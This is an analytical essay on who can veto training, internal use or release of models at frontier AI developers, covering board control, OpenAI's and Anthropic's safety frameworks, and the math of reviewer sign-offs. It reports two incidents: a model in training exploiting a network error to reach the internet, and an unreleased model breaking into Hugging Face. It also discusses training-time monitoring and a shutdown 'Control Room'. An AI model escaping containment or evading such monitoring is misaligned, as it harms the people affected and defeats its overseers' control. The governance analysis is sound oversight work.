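# Who can stop a model: safety vetoes, budgets and leadership change at frontier AI developers

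## The decisions, the people who make them and the companies they work in

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. At several points, people inside these companies decide whether to keep building a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs first. Some developers have given a safety officer, a committee or an outside body the power to veto these decisions. They have written those powers into corporate charters, share terms and published safety policies and, in OpenAI's case, into commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

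A decision right is the recognised power to make, block or reverse a particular decision. An engineer with the password to a computing cluster can stop a training run, but she has no right to do so unless the company has given her one. A committee whose charter lets it halt a release has that right even if it has never used it.

### Five decisions

A training run is the period, often weeks or months, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model to fit its training data. People at the developer decide whether to commit the chips at the start, and can stop the run midway. Refusing costs least before the run begins. Later, the people deciding know that the developer has already spent much of the money.

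Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Customers don't see it, so outsiders may never learn that anyone made a decision about it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a reason to think it may matter more than release. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement in training also improves the automated researchers who produce the next one. He sees a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He thinks fully automating that research could take anywhere from several months to several years, and calls his forecast extremely uncertain. If he is even roughly right, a veto that applies only from public release onward comes too late.

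Public release means offering the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A developer can later withdraw an app, but not weights that others have downloaded.

Changing a developer's safety framework attracts less notice than launching a model. The framework is a published document that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Whoever can amend it can raise a threshold before a model crosses it, so that nobody has to be overruled later.

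How much money and computing power a company allocates to safety also strongly affects whether its reviewers can later block a model. A reviewer without the staff, chips or time to test a model will have no findings on which to base a refusal.

### One release, four levels

Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to release it on a Monday. The safety team finds that users can get the model to help with cyberattacks, and wants three more weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The executives want to keep the date. They answer to the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. At some developers, an outside body in turn chooses the directors.

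If the safety team can only advise, it writes a memo recommending the delay. The chief executive can read the memo and still release the model on Monday without breaking any rule.

A sign-off is an approval that someone must give before a step goes ahead. If the head of safety must sign off on a model, the company can't go ahead with it until she does, whether she has refused, is ill or undecided, or is waiting for late test results.

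A veto is the power to stop a step that others have approved. If a board committee holds a veto over a model's release, the release goes ahead unless the committee acts in time, so its members must hear about a problem early enough and be willing to confront the people who approved it. If the committee's sign-off were required instead, the release would wait until the committee approved it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and a designer who does so may end up with the opposite default from the one intended.

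An override is a higher authority's power to go ahead despite a refusal or adverse advice. If the chief executive can override the head of safety, her sign-off is in effect advice, though it adds a delay and leaves a written record. It still has some value, because the chief executive must take the decision in his own name. If only the board can override her, he has to persuade the directors first, and they may ask for the test results. The effect of such a rule therefore depends on who can reverse a refusal and what happens when nobody acts.

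People at higher levels of the company have more formal authority, which is the right to decide, but they know less about the model. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it usually belongs to whoever has the information. The safety team knows in detail what the model did in testing. The board may know only what is in a two-page summary, perhaps written by the executives who want the Monday release. Directors in that position are unlikely to stop the model, even though they have the right to.

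### What directors owe, and who can replace them

Corporate directors have a fiduciary duty to the company and its stockholders, which legally requires them to make decisions carefully and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and with proper information. A board that held back the Monday model because of its safety team's findings would therefore run little legal risk.

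Directors are under pressure to favour stockholders' financial interests even where the law would let them do otherwise, mainly because of how they are elected, held to account and paid. Anthropic, in explaining its own governance, points out that under the default rules only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because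 this duty sets no fixed weights, a director can cite it to support either delaying or releasing a profitable model. The PBC form also doesn't change who elects, removes or sues the directors. Anthropic judged the form insufficient for that reason and added a trust that holds no equity in the company and now elects most of its board.

OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a PBC, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general made it a condition of not objecting that the PBC's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On paper, then, OpenAI's directors can't weigh stockholders' interests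 in these decisions, whereas Anthropic's directors balance them against other interests on every question. How much this difference matters depends on who decides whether a question is about safety. A release date is both a safety issue and a commercial one, and executives have an obvious reason to present it as commercial. OpenAI's arrangement is also overseen from outside by the attorney general, who under Delaware law represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, in this case all of humanity.

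All of these duties and powers depend on who can appoint and remove the people who hold them. The chief executive can remove the head of safety, the board can remove the chief executive, and the directors answer to whoever can replace them. Someone who cannot get a decision reversed can often get the person who made it replaced, so a committee's veto is hard to assess without knowing who can fill its seats and how quickly.

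A body with the sole power to appoint directors may also lack the sole power to remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a Foundation that appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint those directors as long as it keeps its Class N stock, but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole". Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of OpenAI's original restructuring plan, therefore interprets the right to fire as non-exclusive. If that interpretation is correct, someone else could dismiss a director for siding with the safety team. The Foundation would still choose the successor, which limits the damage, but the dismissal might deter the new director from doing the same.

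Ownership is a poor guide to who makes these decisions. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

### Who controls the developers in late 2026

Two of the six developers below became publicly traded during the year. Elon Musk had merged xAI, the maker of Grok, with his rocket company SpaceX (Arroyo, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, 2026), and SpaceX went public in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June without settling on a date (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026), and its president,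 Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that it would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

| Developer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
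| Google DeepMind | Its parent Alphabet, where Google's founders hold shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Its parent SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds about 85% of the votes |
| Microsoft's AI work | Microsoft's board, which stockholders elect at one vote a share, with no controlling holder |

Neither listing gave public shareholders control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports the board split at Anthropic. The founders' votes come from a single share that carries no economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. But he also found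 that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among public holders.

Musk has more control over SpaceX. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives holders of its ten-vote Class B shares the right to elect a majority of the board, and Musk has about 94 percent of those shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Stockholders' right to sue is also weak. Texas law lets SpaceX bar suits by stockholders who together hold less than 3 percent of its stock, and an arbitration requirement keeps investors from joining in a class action. Google's and Facebook's founders also took supervoting shares before listing, but their stockholders could still go to court in Delaware, according to Mint.

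Only OpenAI and Anthropic have an independent body at the level above the board described in the Monday example, and at Anthropic the founders also hold power at that level. At Meta and at SpaceX, the chief executive is also the controlling stockholder, so he could replace a board that upheld a safety team's refusal against him.

### Why leadership change and outside money are the hard tests

A rule that the head of safety must sign before release can stay the same while a new head signs things that the last one would not have. New appointments to boards and trusts can likewise change how those bodies use their powers without any change to their charters. Anthropic named five initial trustees when it announced its trust; by Lichtenberg's account of October 2026, only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, remained, alongside three newer trustees and an empty seat. Christiano, another of the original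 five, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, writing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Two months earlier, OpenAI had added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its board, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. It would be unfair to guess any of these people's votes from their CVs.

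Some governance rules plan for departures. Anthropic's seven founders have a special share, held through a separate company. If fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, they lose the share after a further transition of 450 days, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust today, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Five departures could therefore shift control of the company without a stockholder vote.

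Outside money doesn't change who makes the decisions, but it makes stopping a model more expensive. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Some of the money goes to a competitor, SpaceX, which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a data centre, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

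Anthropic could still afford a refusal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and it would keep earning revenue from its existing models while a new one was delayed. A three-week delay would be an irritation, but a year's delay would be much more serious, with competitors releasing better models and the compute payments still due. People build these arrangements for refusals of that longer kind.

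Suppliers and investors can exert this pressure without votes. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Lichtenberg names both among the holders of its non-voting stock. Both also have large computing contracts with the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the share filing less generously, as describing a company that will not slow development unless the whole industry does, and that expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Amodei's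 promise is weak evidence either way, because the company had not yet had to give anything up to keep it.

Financial interests can influence a company's overseer as well as the company itself. Anthropic's trust has no economic rights in the business it oversees, but the OpenAI Foundation held equity and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A long halt to a major model could reduce the wealth the Foundation has for its charitable work.

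## Writing down who can stop training, internal use or release

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists what the frameworks share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

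The wording of a framework helps show who can stop a model. Someone who "recommends" gives advice and someone who "approves" signs off, while "oversight" can mean anything from holding a veto to receiving a quarterly presentation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks deserve the closest reading because only those two companies have an independent body above the board. At Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, a safety team overruled by executives can appeal no higher than the corporate board.

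### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model at either threshold, and also during development for a Critical model.

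In the earlier example, a model due for release on Monday turns out to help users with cyberattacks. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. If the model reaches the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones.

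If the SAG finds them insufficient, its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership for final decision-making", and Leadership "can approve or reject" it, so the SAG only advises, however senior its members are. Above Leadership, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "provides oversight of these decisions" and can require OpenAI to halt a release. The company's commitments to the attorneys general set out that power more fully.

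The SAG does have the last word on some earlier questions. It approves the descriptions of how each severe harm could come about, and it makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because the SAG can at least force the executives to make a decision about a model. But it must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, an instruction that suits an adviser better than a body whose job is to block models.

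OpenAI described the board's role more bluntly when it first announced these arrangements in December 2023. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, it promised to send the SAG's reports to Leadership and the board at the same time, and wrote that although Leadership decides, the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". Sending the reports to both at once may matter as much as the right to reverse, because directors then don't depend on a summary from the executives who want to launch. In a February 2025 paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the SAG as a source of "structured oversight and decision making", which could mislead a reader who didn't know that Leadership makes the decisions.

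### A second OpenAI framework, written for regulators

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that its earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where the company goes further than the law requires.

The newer framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the harms it covers. It also sets a much lower threshold, counting a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

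It is vaguer about who decides. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't name an approver. OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable, "as informed by" recommendations from the SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". On a strict reading, OpenAI could comply without the SAG's recommendation if it wasn't ready in time.

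Section 6 of the document, on responsibility, assigns duties to companies within the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". For more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Section 6 identifies which company a regulator would pursue, but not who can stop a release.

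### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives its safety officer a stronger formal role. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, makes a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviewing major contracts, overseeing whether the work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy. The duty to approve is a sign-off in the strict sense, so the Monday model couldn't be released while the RSO was undecided, provided that its release counted as a "relevant" decision. The RSO would decide whether it did.

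The policy's main procedure concerns Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months what dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who "will make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

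The policy names the two officers together and has no rule for when they disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would let the RSO block the chief executive. But the policy also has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO, so a chief executive who was blocked might be able to replace the RSO.

Anthropic needs higher-level approval when its decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the danger its models add on top of the danger that other companies' models create anyway. In that case the board and the trust must both give "explicit approval" to the Risk Report, so the report is blocked if the trustees say nothing. The rule applies where a company is most likely to talk itself into going ahead, because it can argue for almost any release by saying that its rivals will do it anyway.

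The weak point is that the trustees' first formal say on a significantly more capable model could come months after customers start using it. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases such a model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the rule requiring approval from the board and the trust applies only to Risk Reports.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
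|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff test the model; the SAG "is responsible for assessing" the safeguards | "We employ a risk assessment process"; no named group | Internal experts "will conduct risk assessments" |
| Who recommends | The SAG can "recommend deployment" or stronger safeguards | The SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" | Nobody formally; colleagues give feedback on the draft |
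| Who decides | Leadership "can approve or reject" | No named person; a model "may be approved" | The chief executive and RSO "will make the ultimate determination"; the board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can step in afterwards | The SSC "provides oversight" | The Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" in the EU | Nobody named, though the board keeps its general authority over the chief executive |
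| Who is told | Employees "may also request and receive a summary"; the public sees results for major deployments | Readers of model reports and system cards | The board and trust, "promptly" after approval; at least 200 employees see the full report |

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies contained a firmer rule. The company's changelog describes the October 2024 version as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But under Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed the stricter protections known as ASL-3 and the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic could meet that commitment by pausing, but a temporary filter might also be enough.

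Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list unilaterally. It also added public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", Risk Reports, and some outside review of those reports.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

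The argument has some force when a pause would be long and careless rivals are close behind, but it is less convincing as a reason to withdraw the commitment in advance. Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops, even if each would have preferred a general halt. A public promise to stop is also one of the few ways a company can reassure its rivals that they can stop too without losing ground. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's later share filing describes a company that will slow down only if the whole industry does, and his complaint applies equally to the policy.

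OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 suggests that a leading developer can stop alone for a short time. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's account. OpenAI later said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This is evidence against treating every unilateral pause as futile, though 11 days is much shorter than a year and so doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about long pauses.

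With version 3.1, in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, and said this was also true under version 3.0. But any company has that freedom, and unlike the old commitment, it doesn't give the RSO a sentence to cite when the chief executive wants to carry on.

### What rivals' conduct permits

Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower promises that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make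 strong safety arguments of their own, it will delay as needed to match them. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's clause, by contrast, keeps the company's own safeguards as the default. OpenAI may lower them only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is doing so, and remain more protective than the other developer.

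If Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its clause releases it from its duty to delay, whereas OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place under the same uncertainty. Companies are usually in this position. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its scenarios apply, and OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal. A drafter who wants to leave some room for competition should therefore follow OpenAI and put the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its commitments.

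OpenAI's clause still has weaknesses. A promise to be more protective than a rival means little if the rival is careless enough. OpenAI can also reach a similar result more easily, because the SAG may consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, under a rule that doesn't require a public admission.

### Training and internal use

A rule that applies only from public release does not address the danger Christiano described, of models speeding up AI research inside the company. The Preparedness Framework also covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, but its requirements depend on the type of capability. Before large-scale internal use of a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. For biological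 and chemical risks, safeguards against misuse need to be ready only before external deployment. For AI self-improvement, the only listed requirement at High is security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft.

That last requirement looks weak. A High model in this category would in effect give every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the main worry is what the model might do while helping to build its successor. OpenAI does list, as a potential response for any model that reaches High in any category, a report on safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's first reaction to the April 2025 text, called the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment a great improvement. But it also said that OpenAI hadn't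 specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The procedures in OpenAI's narrower Frontier Governance Framework apply to models the company has deployed externally. They apply to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Anthropic deals with internal use mainly through disclosure. Its Risk Reports must cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks of serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of earlier models. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically. Within 30 days of deciding that an internal model goes significantly beyond what it has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis. If it deployed a model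 internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Apart from the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, these rules wouldn't stop Anthropic from starting to use a model. They require it to explain itself afterwards, which would help an outsider judge its conduct over a year.

Rules for training are even harder to write, because nobody knows at the start what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's framework applies during development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. Staff then choose a point in the training run at which to assess the model. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not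 been running its monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI then required a new form of monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring checks every token the model processes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI deserves credit for imposing this on itself. But the rule still depends on someone's estimate of a model's capability, the same kind of judgment that failed in July. A trigger that staff can check beforehand, such as the amount of computing power in a run or whether the model has internet access, would avoid this problem.

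OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. IT之家 reports that OpenAI is introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases. It also reports that the company has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop. A framework then has to specify who may give that order, and whether they can do so outside working hours without first reaching the chief executive.

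### Silence and overrides

Many frameworks cover in detail what happens when people disagree, but include little about what happens when they don't answer. By default, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Once Leadership decides that it has, the release goes ahead unless and until an oversight committee notices a problem and acts on it. At Anthropic, silence from the chief executive or the RSO holds up a Risk Report. Silence from the board and the trust holds it up only when marginal risk plays a major role. Otherwise, they only receive the decision.

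Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a deadline for these decisions, so an overworked committee that holds only a veto can lose its chance to object before it has discussed the model.

Written records of an override also matter because an executive who knows that others will read them is likely to think harder before rejecting safety advice. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore compare the recommendation with what the company did. This comparison would be harder for the public, because OpenAI's list of what it will publish about a major deployment includes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not the SAG's recommendation.

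At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO share the decision, so there is no separate adviser for the chief executive to overrule. The two officers must send the directors and trustees the internal feedback, including any dissent, along with the report. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. All staff with regular clearance could see it until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because of the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on such reports. These arrangements let critics inside the company be heard but give them no power to stop training, internal use or release.

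### Who may change the document

All of these rules can be changed. Under section 7 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the SAG, several senior officers and the executive leadership may propose updates. The company's legal function runs the process and determines which updates are necessary to keep the document adequate. OpenAI then presents material updates to the SSC and the Irish company's directors "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its justification for them within 30 days of the update. The section's heading refers to an "approval process", but the text doesn't name anyone who approves updates.

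Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer about who can change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An RSO who objected to a weaker version could presumably refuse to propose it. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect.

The trustees don't have the same protection. Suppose Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly on the ground that its rivals are doing worse, and the trustees refuse to approve the Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO could propose deleting the requirement for the trust's approval. The board could consult the trustees and then adopt the change over their objections. Anthropic could publish the new policy that day, and the two officers could then approve the report themselves. None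 of this would break the policy. There are two real deterrents, both outside the approval rule. The trust elects a majority of the directors, who may not want to humiliate it, and the changelog would show everybody what had happened.

The record contains nothing that crude. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes tightened control. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

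Other changes relaxed a requirement that had become awkward. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The company's explanation that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing is plausible, but it still extended a deadline after missing it.

The threshold for automated AI research matters more. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy didn't yet require one. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

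Under version 3.4, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it enough that the overall rate stayed constant.

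Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration and a constant rate is some evidence that this hasn't begun. But the same definition determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and when its promises to delay take effect. A technical edit to the threshold can postpone both duties, and few readers of the changelog would realise that it changes who can stop a model.

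OpenAI faced a similar problem with a model called Astra. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin reported that by then the company had paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and had put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and described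 stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI did stop some of its work, so the clause had some effect. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified an adequate standard. Twenty-five days passed between the first warning and the plan for release, which may have been enough time for good engineers who had already started on the problem. An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI based the standard on the danger or on what it could finish by the launch.

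Two provisions can make this kind of escape harder. A company should need the consent of any body that holds a sign-off or veto before amending the clause that grants that power or the definitions that decide when it applies. A model already under review should stay under the rules in force when the review began. Developers could still update their frameworks as the science improves, which Anthropic and OpenAI both have good reason to do.

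## Choosing between advice, joint sign-off and a veto

Protecting a reviewer's power from amendment is worthwhile only if the reviewer has the right power. A developer could give its reviewers an advisory role, a joint sign-off or a veto each. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, though for investment projects rather than AI models. In both cases, several fallible people examine a proposal, and a rule combines their opinions into one decision.

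### Fewer bad releases, more good ones held back

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a "hierarchy", where a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, with a "polyarchy", where one approval is enough. Requiring everyone's approval lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees that require any number of approvals between one and all.

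Suppose three reviewers independently examine the model due for release on Monday. Each would pass a safe model 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time. If any one of them can block the release, an unsafe model is released only when all three pass it, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a safe model also needs all three approvals, and gets them 85.7 percent of the time. If the reviewers decide by majority vote instead, 10.4 percent of unsafe models and 99.3 percent of safe ones get through.

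Individual vetoes stop about ten more of every hundred unsafe models than majority voting does, but they also hold back about 14 more of every hundred safe ones. Whether they are worth having depends on how common unsafe models are and how much damage they do. If nine models in ten are safe, vetoes are worth having once an unsafe release does more than about 13 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe model. If 99 in 100 are safe, it has to do about 140 times as much. Wrongly holding back a model often means only a few weeks' delay, so a model that might help someone kill thousands of people would easily exceed both thresholds. A small chatbot update may not reach even the lower one.

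Joint sign-off and individual vetoes give the same results in this calculation because it assumes that every reviewer answers in time. Suppose each of the three fails to answer by Monday 30 percent of the time. With vetoes, 8.5 percent of unsafe models are then released instead of 0.8 percent, because silence counts as consent. With joint sign-off, only 0.3 percent are released, but only 29 percent of safe models are released on the planned day. A company that chooses joint sign-off should name deputies for its reviewers, because otherwise the delays will soon make its executives want to abolish it.

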